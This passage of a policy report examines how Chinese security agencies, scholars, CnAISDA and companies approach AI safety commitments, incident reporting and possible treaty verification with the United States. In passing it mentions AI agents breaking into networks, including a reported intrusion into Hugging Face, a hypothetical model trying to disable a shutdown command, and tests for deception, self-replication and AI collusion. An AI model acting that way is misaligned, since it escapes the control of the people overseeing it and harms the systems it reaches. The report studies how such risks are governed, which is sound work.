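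The MSS, which handles espionage and threats to the state, did not sign those measures. It has an interest in AI that can find weaknesses in software, an ability that helps both defenders and spies. Rules from 2021 require makers of network products to report newly discovered flaws to MIIT within two days. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traced how such reports can reach the MSS. An American company would have good reason to fear that details of an AI incident might reach the ministry the same way.

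The incident channel that Beijing and Washington agreed in September 2026 will raise that problem early. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Each government would first have to require its companies to report such incidents, and the two would then need a common threshold for telling each other. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. The police and the MSS are likely to have strong views on that, since a report about an attack can reveal how investigators detected it.

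### Liu Chong's proposal for a shared vocabulary

Liu Chong, who directs a centre for technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank affiliated with the MSS, has suggested how such a threshold might develop. In September 2026, days after the two presidents agreed to set up the incident channel, he proposed that China and the United States begin with a common language for AI risks. The South China Morning Post reported his article, and the Korean news agency Newspim summarised that report in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안* (2026). His broad argument is clear from the summary, but his exact wording may have changed.

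Liu thinks AI is developing too quickly for anyone to draw a reliable line between safe and dangerous systems. He wants responses that become stronger as the risk grows, rather than abstract red lines. The two countries would first agree on how much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous autonomy, which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident, and at what point developers should slow or stop training.

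Under a scheme of this kind, if an agent in a Chinese laboratory copied files it was not supposed to touch, the laboratory might simply fix the fault. If the agent reached a computer outside the laboratory, the government might notify Washington, and if new versions kept escaping, it might order training to stop. Liu's summary does not set out these steps, but the example illustrates how shared definitions could lead to graded responses.

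It is remarkable that Liu, who works at an MSS-affiliated institute, raises the subject of slowing or stopping training, because the civilian ministries' plans offer little support for it. His proposal is an idea in an article and has no legal force. If the governments adopted his definitions, that would be a political commitment. A rule that each government must report certain incidents would be a notification duty, and an agreed point at which training had to stop could become a binding standard. That standard would become a verified limit only with outside checks, which do not appear in Newspim's summary. Liu specifically says that the countries need not share core technology or model parameters.

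He also argues that American companies should take the lead in disclosing information about risks, because many leading American models are closed. He wants stronger supervision of frontier companies so that a handful of them do not set the direction of AI governance, and he thinks mature safety tools should become public goods. American negotiators might see the demand for disclosure as an attempt to learn about their companies' models, even though it excludes model parameters.

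Other Chinese scholars favour fixed boundaries. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao argues that Washington and Beijing should define and recognise each other's security red lines. A red line is easier for a leader to understand in a crisis, and a rule such as "no AI system may launch a nuclear weapon" will not be out of date next year. Liu's flexible approach seems better suited to model testing, where the dangerous abilities keep changing. But under his approach, governments could argue endlessly over whether a risk had risen to the next level, especially if moving up meant stopping a valuable training run.

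CICIR's connection to the MSS makes the article more interesting than an ordinary academic paper, but it does not make Liu a spokesman for the ministry. The ministry may have wanted to test an idea before the next talks, or Liu may have given his own views within limits his superiors accepted. Either way, an institute close to the intelligence service let one of its directors discuss conditions for stopping AI training.

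### The security case against inspection

No PLA or MSS document quoted here makes a case against foreign AI inspectors, but the two institutions' responsibilities provide grounds for a serious one.

An inspector checking whether a training run in a large data centre had exceeded a limit could also learn which chips China possesses, how it obtained them under American export controls and where its engineers have found ways around shortages. The visit could also expose weaknesses that a future cyberattack could exploit. If the centre served both companies and the armed forces, records of who used the computers might reveal a military programme. China could keep military work in separate buildings, but the treaty would then not cover some of the systems that other governments feared most.

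China can cite the UN weapons inspections in Iraq as a precedent. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used them to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces. Chinese officers would have to assume that someone might try this again, even if an oversight agency promised to choose its staff carefully.

China has far fewer nuclear weapons than the United States and depends on enough of them surviving a first strike to retaliate. According to *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, published by Sinification, a newsletter that translates Chinese commentary, Chinese scholars worry that American reluctance to accept China's ability to retaliate could mean Washington is considering a pre-emptive strike. To someone with that fear, openness about the AI that helps hide missiles or detect an attack could make war more likely. The United States would give up secrets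 too, but its larger arsenal leaves it more room for error.

The case against inspections is weaker when they are designed to reveal less. An agency might check sealed meters that record only how much computing power a data centre uses, or let Chinese staff run an agreed test while foreigners watch. A military that expects its rival to cheat would still need convincing. These methods would also do little about secret facilities, where a government would be most likely to break a treaty.

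### The security case for agreed limits

The same fears give the PLA reasons to want some limits. If American AI became good enough to find mobile missiles or submarines, China's smaller nuclear force would be at greater risk. An agreement that restricted the use of AI against nuclear forces could therefore benefit China more than the United States. It would also reduce the pressure on Beijing to use software to speed up its own response, and so lower the risk that a false alarm leads to a launch.

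Accidents are another reason for oversight. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim was a company and the attackers' origin eventually became clear. If a Chinese agent broke into an American military network during a crisis over Taiwan, Washington would have to decide whether it was a mistake or the start of a war. A common definition of such incidents and a duty to report them would help China persuade Washington that it had not ordered the attack. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

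Militaries have handled comparable risks without giving each other free access. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular talks informed by the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which Chinese and American officers discuss safety at sea. They attribute the success of such arrangements to regular meetings, a narrow agenda and practical value for both sides. But China cancelled a round of the maritime talks in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and the talks did not resume until 2024. If an AI channel were closed in the same way, the two countries would lose it when they most needed it.

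Legally binding rules might last longer, although a duty to report incidents is difficult to enforce if the other side never learns of them. Limits on AI in nuclear command are even harder to check. Inspectors can count missile silos, but they cannot easily prove that a computer inside a command post only advises its operators, and a programmer could change its role after the inspectors left. For the military uses that frighten both sides most, each government may have to rely largely on the other's interest in keeping control of its own weapons.

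## Academic internationalists and the China AI Safety and Development Association

A small group of Chinese scientists and policy scholars has warned about severe AI risks more bluntly than any ministry has. These academic internationalists want governments to cooperate before AI systems become too capable to control, and some hold advisory posts that let them make this case to officials. They agree more about the danger than about how to address it, and their proposals range from pausing development to improving contact between laboratories.

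### From a pause to technical exchange

Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field. In July 2024 he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that people had found a way to create a "new species" far more powerful than themselves, and warned, "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*). His proposals have been milder. At a meeting in July 2026 he called for open methods, shared standards and reproducible tests (Institute for AI International Governance, 2026, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”*). He did not call for the standards to be binding, though they could become so.

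Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has gone furthest in supporting limits on AI development. He signed a 2023 open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, though a temporary halt by companies is much weaker than a treaty with inspectors. According to MIRI, he said on an April 2026 panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders that nobody had "a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough" to avoid catastrophic risk. If he is right, no test could certify such a system, which suggests that nobody should build one yet.

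Xue Lan, a public policy scholar at Tsinghua, has the most detailed plan. Xue (2026) argued in *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* that global governance lacks a middle layer with both legitimacy and the power to carry out decisions. The UN has legitimacy but acts slowly, the AI summits set agendas without binding anyone, and industry self-regulation lacks public accountability. He also complained that countries test frontier models by different methods and cannot check each other's conclusions.

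Xue would have the UN concentrate on building capacity in poorer countries, while standards bodies and research institutes arrange for countries to recognise each other's safety tests. China and the United States, or small groups of states, would handle the most sensitive subjects. He wants "interface rules" to connect these levels, specifying, for instance, how a UN process would recognise a test that a standards body had approved. He proposes that WAICO's first working groups cover loss of control, attacks on critical infrastructure, and the use of AI to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. China's published aims for WAICO are much less specific about frontier risk.

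He also expected Washington and Beijing to begin with a mechanism for notifying each other of risks from frontier models. His essay came out on 8 October 2026 but refers to the September summit as still to come, so he apparently wrote it before the two presidents agreed on their incident channel. He may have helped promote the idea or known what negotiators were planning. He does not say whether notification should be a legal duty.

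Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who heads Tsinghua's security centre, puts more weight on keeping scientists in contact. In a February 2025 newspaper article, she urged the major AI powers to protect work on catastrophic risks from their political quarrels. She also defended open models against the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that releasing the most powerful ones could lead to catastrophe. Fu conceded that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that outsiders can find flaws in them more easily. Even Chinese scholars who take severe risks seriously might therefore resist a treaty that banned the release of the strongest models' weights.

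Two of her colleagues share her interest in dialogue. Xiao Qian has argued for rebuilding trust with the United States to address existential risks. Sun Chenghao is more cautious about how far the two countries can cooperate as rivals. Arab48's *تهديد للأمن القومي* (2026) reports his view that competition could obstruct joint model testing and emergency communication, and that some people in China fear security concerns will become a pretext for holding back its technology.

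Zhang Ya-Qin, a Tsinghua scientist and former president of the internet company Baidu, was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio led. The role is evidence that he takes AI safety seriously, but it does not show what kind of international rules he would support.

Many other Chinese academics give priority to development. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, told Lin and Chen that China's guiding principle was for AI to benefit all humanity (*From digital to embodied intelligence*). Sixteen Chinese scientific associations called for an "open, fair, inclusive and effective" global framework in April 2026 (Jiang, 2026, *Chinese groups call for global AI governance framework*). The associations included safety among their aims, but their language is much closer to the foreign ministry's than to Zeng's.

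In private conversations at the 2026 World AI Conference, several people told Alvin Graylin of Asia Society, without prompting, that they supported an IAEA-style international standard for safety evaluation. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, does not name these people, so readers cannot tell how much influence they have. But the standard they supported is a common way of testing models, which governments could adopt without letting inspectors into data centres.

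### Agile governance and the problem of a fixed treaty

Xue is one of the main developers of "agile governance", an approach to regulating technology that changes faster than governments can write rules. Regulators normally gather evidence, consult widely and try to close every gap before they issue rules. In *Agile Governance*, a June 2026 podcast episode, Xue told Kuo that AI will have changed by the time they finish. He thinks regulators should move quickly and accept that their rules will be incomplete. He also wants regulators and companies to stop treating each other as enemies.

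The NDRC's plans for an AI law are similar. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the commission, said the government was speeding up AI legislation and would set safety standards for a model's whole life cycle. Officials would regularly assess the rules and revise outdated clauses, according to Phoenix's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026). Companies would get transition periods and "sandboxes", in which they could test products under lighter rules. They would also have to do more to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities.

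Treaties are harder to revise. Suppose states had agreed in 2023 to restrict any training run above a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to get much more capability from the same chips, so dangerous models might now fall below the threshold. Renegotiating the threshold could take years, and any state whose companies benefited from the old one would have a reason to delay.

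The cooperative side of agile governance is also hard to reconcile with verification. If a Chinese company told the CAC that its model had tried to disable a shutdown command, an agile regulator might quietly help it fix the fault. A treaty might require the CAC to report the same event to Washington, which would give the company a reason to tell the CAC less. Treaty inspectors exist because states suspect each other of cheating, so they cannot simply adopt the relationship Xue recommends between a government and its companies.

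A treaty could reduce the conflict by requiring tests of frontier models and leaving the choice of tests to an expert body that updates them every few months. The Montreal Protocol similarly lets its members tighten the schedule for an ozone-depleting chemical already on its list without ratifying a new agreement. Xue's essay ends by calling for mechanisms that can operate, be verified and expand, and he would rather start them than wait for a perfect plan. His position is therefore compatible with a binding treaty whose technical details can change, but much less so with a permanent numerical cap.

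### How CnAISDA came about

The group's main institutional success grew out of China's wish to join an international network of AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States announced their institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, and other governments followed. In 2024 the Biden administration was preparing the network's first meeting. Sheehan reports that China did not want to be left out, and that foreign contacts told the country it would need its own institute even to be considered. Some leading Chinese experts began pressing the government to create one.

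The academic internationalists gained a useful text to cite in July 2024, when the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy, called for a system of AI safety supervision. The plenum did not call for a new institute or specify which risks the system should cover. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai were setting up institutions, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's safety institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June and presented a similar body at the United Nations in September.

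Singer and his co-authors documented this competition among research groups. Sheehan does not identify the government agencies that reportedly also competed, so naming the losers or assuming that they opposed safety work would be a guess. An agency might have wanted control because it cared about the subject, or because the institute would bring money and invitations abroad.

The government settled on an association of existing organisations, which Singer and colleagues think spared it from choosing between them. CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit, where Fu Ying presented it as China's equivalent of the foreign institutes. Just before the summit, DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted its creation as a bid to be included in international discussions. The bid does not seem to have succeeded, because Xue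 was still criticising the international network as exclusive in his 2026 essay.

### Members, money and powers

Eight institutions founded CnAISDA, and most have close ties to the state.

| Founding member | Connection to the state | Relevance to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | State university | Employs Yao, Xue and Fu; CnAISDA's address is there |
| Peking University | State university | Research on making AI follow human intentions |
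| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Government-backed | Evaluates models and hosts a major AI conference |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed | Builds and tests frontier models |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute founded by Yao | Co-hosted the Paris launch |
| Institute of Automation | Part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Employs Zeng |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Under MIIT | Testing and standards |
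| China Center for Information Industry Development | Under MIIT | Industrial research; supports trade associations |

The last of these is a surprising choice because the centre had little previous involvement in AI safety and one of its arms offers testing services to the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industrial interests within the association. Another member, the Beijing Academy, causes diplomatic difficulties because the United States put it on its Entity List in March 2025. The listing restricts American exports to the academy and probably discourages American researchers even from contact that is permitted.

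CnAISDA has very modest resources for a national institute. Britain's equivalent started with an annual budget of £50 million and more than 100 full-time staff. In October 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described CnAISDA as having no dedicated staff and no budget of its own. The association's public description of itself in July 2026 still mentioned neither. Its members can lend it people and money, so it may be able to do more than this suggests.

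The association's legal status is also unclear. Sheehan understands that it is not formally part of the government, though it reportedly sits under the NDRC and an NDRC official has publicly confirmed that the government supports it. The association speaks of "representing China" in exchanges with foreign safety institutes. No known law or regulation lets it demand access to a model, order a company to run a test or stop a release.

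The association's visible activity is mostly meetings. At the 2025 World AI Conference it hosted panels on subjects including technical ways to verify international agreements. In July 2026 it organised a closed-door evening session in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including conference delegates from the United States, Britain and India. Speakers presented a safety benchmark and a "maturity model" for rating how well an organisation manages AI safety. Participants also discussed what role AI safety institutions should have; China had launched one in February 2025.

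### Yellow lines and red lines in Shanghai

The most concrete technical work comes from one of the association's members. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as a voluntary model for developers.

The framework has a yellow line, which gives early warning that a model is approaching a dangerous ability, and a red line, which marks a risk that developers should not accept. The idea comes from an earlier paper, *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), which cites Anthropic's safety policies as a precedent. The paper's title refers to a graph on which capability and safety rise at the same rate. In that paper, a model below the yellow line needs only basic testing, while one above it needs stricter checks and protections. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that crossing a red line in the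 framework can lead to restrictions on further development or public release.

One red line in biology is a model that makes harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread. Evaluators look for signs of this with tests such as WMDP-Bio, which asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research tasks. A high score is only indirect evidence of danger, because someone trying to make a pathogen also needs materials, equipment and skill. A low score can also mislead if the evaluators have not drawn out everything the model can do.

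The laboratory published its first results in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which covered Chinese and foreign models. The evaluators examined seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research, but most crossed it for persuasion. For biological and chemical risks, the evaluators could not rule out that most models were already in the yellow zone.

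These results are now old, especially for cyber offence. According to Xue's essay, Mythos, a 2026 Anthropic model, can find software vulnerabilities on a large scale by itself. The exercise still matters because Chinese evaluators studied many of the same risks as their British and American counterparts and used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute. If governments ever wanted to recognise each other's results, as Xue proposes, they would have some common methods to start from.

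However, the laboratory would be an awkward choice as China's national examiner because it trains its own models and would be judging competitors. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the Asia Society collection, found little public evidence that the laboratory can legally require companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek to hand over unreleased models, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve a model. Even a clear finding that a private model had crossed a red line might therefore have no legal effect.

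Others are extending this work. Zeng's institute in Beijing helped produce Tong, Zhao and colleagues' *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), a set of evaluations covering autonomous agents and catastrophic risks, among other subjects. In November 2026 Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a separate framework for models with openly available weights. These models pose a particular problem for any red line because a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

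### How advice reaches officials

Expert committees provide the clearest route to influence. Xue chairs a national committee on AI governance, and Zeng is a member. In the ethical norms it wrote for MOST in 2021, the committee called for AI to be kept under human control. According to MIRI, Xi used similar words in Shanghai in July 2026 and also called for measures to "forestall loss of control". The committee used this language early, but human control is a common enough idea that Xi's speechwriters could have found it elsewhere.

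Scholars also draft papers for a wider policy audience. Xue led the writing of a 2024 report, by several Chinese institutions, that described AI safety as a global public good. The two MIIT institutes in CnAISDA reach policymakers more directly, through their ordinary work for the ministry.

The Politburo, a body of about two dozen senior party leaders, sometimes invites experts to lecture at its study sessions. Its April 2025 session on AI included a warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and a call for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues see this as a sign that the people behind CnAISDA may be influencing the leadership. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the lecturer, Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University, is not among CnAISDA's listed leaders, and Chinese officials use similar terms when they plan for floods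 or epidemics.

CnAISDA is the best example of advice changing policy. Experts asked for a safety institute, the bureaucracy debated the request, and the government backed a new body. The experts' argument succeeded partly because it served another official aim, getting China into the international network. But they got less than a British-style institute, because the government gave the association no testing powers.

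Advice to stop building more powerful systems has had no comparable effect. Zeng signed the 2023 pause letter, but two years later the State Council called for breakthroughs in very large computing clusters. The comparison is imperfect because the letter was addressed to laboratories and governments around the world and was not a formal proposal to Beijing. Zeng kept his place in Chinese policy circles, so the government evidently tolerates his opinion, but its plans favor building more powerful systems.

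### A face for foreign audiences?

A sceptic could argue that the scholars' main job is to reassure foreigners. CnAISDA's website was only in English in 2025. The association's English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order.

A more important difference between the two versions of the association's founding text is that the English one calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese one asks only for early warning about such systems. This may be loose translation, but it matters because a government can be held to a threshold. The Chinese version is still ambitious in places. Like the English one, it says that the international community should be able to stop dangerous models from spreading and operating, and any body that could do that would need considerable power over developers.

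Yao's warning about elimination is also hard to dismiss as a performance for foreigners, since he gave it at a major conference in China. Zeng's institute and the Shanghai laboratory test models, which would be expensive to do just to create an impression. Triolo heard a leading AI safety researcher joke that Xi's remarks on safety in Shanghai "could have been written by me".

Graylin came away from the same conference less encouraged than Triolo, who saw Chinese thinking beginning to change. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice still mostly meant information control, and he thought proposals about loss of control were unlikely to progress. His account is better evidence of what officials were enforcing, while Triolo relied mainly on technical presentations and discussions, where people who worry about frontier risk are likely to be over-represented.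 The CAC-guided safety framework that followed in September gives Triolo's view some support because it covers loss of control in detail, but it is voluntary.

The scholars' diplomatic and domestic roles may also reinforce each other. Scholars whom foreign scientists trust are useful to the government, so officials have a reason to consult them and include them in policy discussions. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Arab48 that advances in model capabilities and prominent incidents had moved safety up the Chinese agenda. If so, the scholars' influence may depend less on their international reputation than on whether events continue to support their warnings.

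## Companies: voluntary safety commitments

Researchers can propose red lines, but developers decide what to train, test and release. Chinese developers have made two main sets of safety promises. Zhipu, a Beijing start-up, joined an international pledge in Seoul in May 2024, and 17 companies signed a domestic one that December. Neither pledge is legally binding, and both fall outside the four degrees of obligation, since even a political commitment is a promise between states.

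### From Seoul to the Industry Alliance

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* highlighted their promise not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. Each company agreed to define its own red lines and publish a framework for managing severe dangers.

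Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the international safety pledge at the Seoul summit. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies beforehand, and thinks their absence did not necessarily mean they were uninterested. Zhipu was able to sign even though the Chinese government did not join a separate statement by governments at the summit (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*).

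The domestic pledge came from the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium that MIIT guides. The AIIA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists among its first signatories Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, a ByteDance subsidiary, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and the state-owned carrier China Mobile. Moonshot, which later built Kimi K3, is not on the list.

The signatories promised to put a named leader in charge of safety and to have specialists attack each model before release to find weaknesses (red-teaming). They also promised to protect data and infrastructure, disclose what their models can and cannot do, and study frontier risks. Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the pledge because the language is so similar, and in places identical. But the Chinese pledge has no red lines. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government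 was trying to show that it welcomed AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is more sceptical and calls the pledge an example of "imagined convergence" with foreign concerns. The testing commitment gives this view some support, as it calls for developers of large models to concentrate on general abilities and on fields such as education, health care, finance and law, and does not mention weapons or escape from human control. The research commitment, however, mentions "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

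Seven months later, at the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) released a revised text that omitted those words. CAICT is the MIIT institute that runs the alliance's secretariat. The security news site Secrss republished CAICT's article with the full text in both languages.

| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | Industry Alliance, December 2024 | Revision, July 2025 |
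|---|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds | Red lines that each company defines | "Realistic" risk baselines that each company defines | Unchanged |
| If a company cannot reduce the risk | Do not develop or deploy the model | No promise to stop | No promise to stop |
| Frontier risks | Severe risks beyond the company's red lines | Bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots | Misuse in "high-risk scenarios" |
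| Disclosure | A published safety framework | Safety measures, and each model's abilities, limits and risks | Unchanged |
| International cooperation | A joint pledge by companies from several countries | No separate commitment | Share experience of identifying and controlling risks |

The revision added a line on misuse and removed the only reference to loss of control. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* interprets the new line as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. CAICT did not explain the deletion. The English and Chinese versions also differ slightly. The English version describes self-discipline as critical to gaining the trust of "the international community", while the Chinese version mentions only society.

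Accounts conflict over who signed the revision. *Frontier Safety Policies* reports that five companies new to the pledge signed it, and AI Frontiers noted DeepSeek's absence. A reader commenting on the AI Frontiers article objected that no company had signed, because the text was a plan for future work. CAICT's article describes the revision as an initiative by the members of CnAISDA, the national safety network, and names no company signatories. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it had abandoned its earlier promise.

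### What the companies have done since

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks, while the domestic pledge had no timetable, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025). AI Frontiers found in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, although it described compliance elsewhere as patchy too. The following month, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies worldwide with frontier safety frameworks, more than double the number a year earlier.

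In November 2026, 21 months after the Paris deadline, Zhipu, under its international name Z.AI, published a safety framework for open-weight models that it had written with Concordia AI. The framework would fulfil Zhipu's Seoul promise only if the company applied it to its own releases, including any model that crossed a red line.

DeepSeek has a poor record on disclosure and received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), as did the American company xAI and France's Mistral. Chinese companies are behind on publication, since all five companies that the index credits with publishing or updating fuller safety frameworks are American. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, so the grades reflect its view of good practice, but anyone can check whether a company has published a framework. The index's reviewers also found that Anthropic,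 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause at specified danger thresholds, the most demanding of the Seoul commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

DeepSeek may do more safety testing than it publishes. *Frontier Safety Policies* says the company has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber abilities without releasing the results. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites at least one anonymous source for a claim that DeepSeek tests for dangerous abilities before each release. Even if the claim is true, outsiders cannot tell how hard the tests are or whether a bad result would delay a release. The comment under the AI Frontiers article says that DeepSeek and other large companies disclosed in July 2025 how they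 had carried out the first pledge. That would satisfy part of the pledge's transparency section, though the companies would be reporting on themselves.

Outside testers have found weaknesses. In July 2025, CAICT examined 15 code-writing models, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable", according to ChinAI (2026), a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. CAICT's concerns included how often people without expertise could get a model to produce complete attack code. Most of the published results are anonymous, so customers could not tell whose models had done badly.

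CAICT and Ant Group, which signed the pledge, also tested DeepSeek's R1 model and found that 6 per cent of its reasoning traces touched on sensitive categories. They treated this as a new kind of content risk, which suggests that Chinese testers use the word "safety" broadly. More recently, Britain's AI Security Institute found DeepSeek's safeguards against cyber misuse easy to bypass, according to the newsletter AI Under Heaven.

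Company safety practices showed some signs of change in 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, curbs on offensive cyber use of Moonshot's Kimi and a new safety department at ByteDance. In August, Concordia's monitoring platform recorded a severalfold rise in its risk indices, and several models crossed a key threshold. The companies may therefore be adding protections more slowly than their models are becoming dangerous.

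Companies respond more visibly when a regulator is pressing them. During a CAC enforcement campaign in 2026, officials dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to the law firm Merits & Tree. In the official account, which the firm relays, MiniMax responded by blocking attempts to write viruses and phishing software, Zhipu built a moderation model for several types of media, and DeepSeek added checks for abnormal training data. Some of these measures match the voluntary pledge, but the companies took them while officials were ordering products off the market.

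### The institute behind the pledge

CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* explains that the institute organises corporate commitments alongside its testing and standards work. A Chinese company that refused to sign would be turning down an institute that may later test its products and help write the standards they must meet. Signing is therefore weaker evidence of a company's own convictions than it would be if the organiser had no ties to a ministry.

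Siddiqui and colleagues note that companies can also shape policy through standards bodies and national consultations, and by publishing frameworks that anticipate regulation. In early 2025, according to Singer, Premier Li Qiang invited DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on the draft of the government's annual work report. The invitation gave Liang access to the leadership, but there is no public record that he used it to discuss international rules.

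None of the pledge's provisions on frontier risk has become a filing requirement. The 2023 measures required developers to test public chatbots more than a year before they pledged to test their models, and the required tests still mainly concern content. CAICT's safety benchmark goes further than the filing rules. A second version, released in February 2026, added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. But CAICT's evaluations, for which it issues certificates, are voluntary, so a company that expected to fail could skip them and still file its chatbot.

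A standard could close that gap. TC260, the committee behind the chatbot tests, set up a working group on AI safety in early 2026, which may speed up national standards. *Frontier Safety Policies* recommends going further by requiring frontier developers to test for catastrophic risks and maintain a plan for what they will do if a model crosses a threshold. The paper argues that this would fit China's emergency management system, which already divides disaster response into phases, starting with prevention and early warning.

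### What companies stand to gain and lose

Common safety tests could help Chinese companies sell abroad. A Malaysian hospital choosing between Qwen and an American model can check very little about either. If Malaysian regulators accepted a certificate from a Chinese laboratory, Alibaba would avoid a second round of testing and could answer doubts about Chinese technology. The pledge has already brought some recognition, since the 2026 International AI Safety Report mentions the 17 companies' commitments, according to China Daily. A company with weak safeguards would be less likely to welcome a demanding test, especially if the testers named the companies that did poorly.

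Controls on model releases would threaten the many Chinese developers whose business strategy is to publish their models' weights. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that many Chinese laboratories began by building on Meta's open-weight Llama models. They are now major suppliers themselves. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that cheap, powerful open models attract users worldwide and support Beijing's bid to set international rules.

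Open release also helps with the shortage of chips. In July 2026 Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Scientific American reported that the company still planned to publish the weights by the end of the month so that other organisations could host the model on their own machines. Moonshot could gain users and influence that way without having the chips to serve every user itself.

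A treaty might require developers to withhold any model that could help an amateur make a biological weapon until they had fixed the problem. A company that keeps its weights private could add filters, watch for suspicious users and then sell access. Moonshot, which publishes its weights, could add the same filters, but users could remove them from a downloaded copy. The rule would therefore burden open developers much more than closed ones. Since the leading American companies mostly keep their models closed, Chinese companies might well suspect that the rule was aimed at them.

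Beijing may restrict Chinese companies' most advanced models before any treaty does. From June 2026, the commerce ministry led closed-door talks about limiting foreign access to these models, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu among the companies involved, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the strongest future models inside China. When the ministry proposed its new export controls in October, Concordia AI concluded that they would not end the release of open-weight models. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, the Jamestown Foundation expects that officials may instead apply stricter rules to riskier models.

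The reason for such controls would affect how useful they are to an international agreement. A contributor to a DigiChina forum could not tell whether officials were worried about dangerous models or about losing Chinese technology to foreigners. A rule against leaks might still let a company use a dangerous model at home, which a safety rule would have to cover. In Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, Graham Webster infers from the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 that Beijing did not consider their risks unacceptable. That inference is reasonable, but it is weak evidence of how Beijing would treat a model with much stronger cyber or biological abilities.

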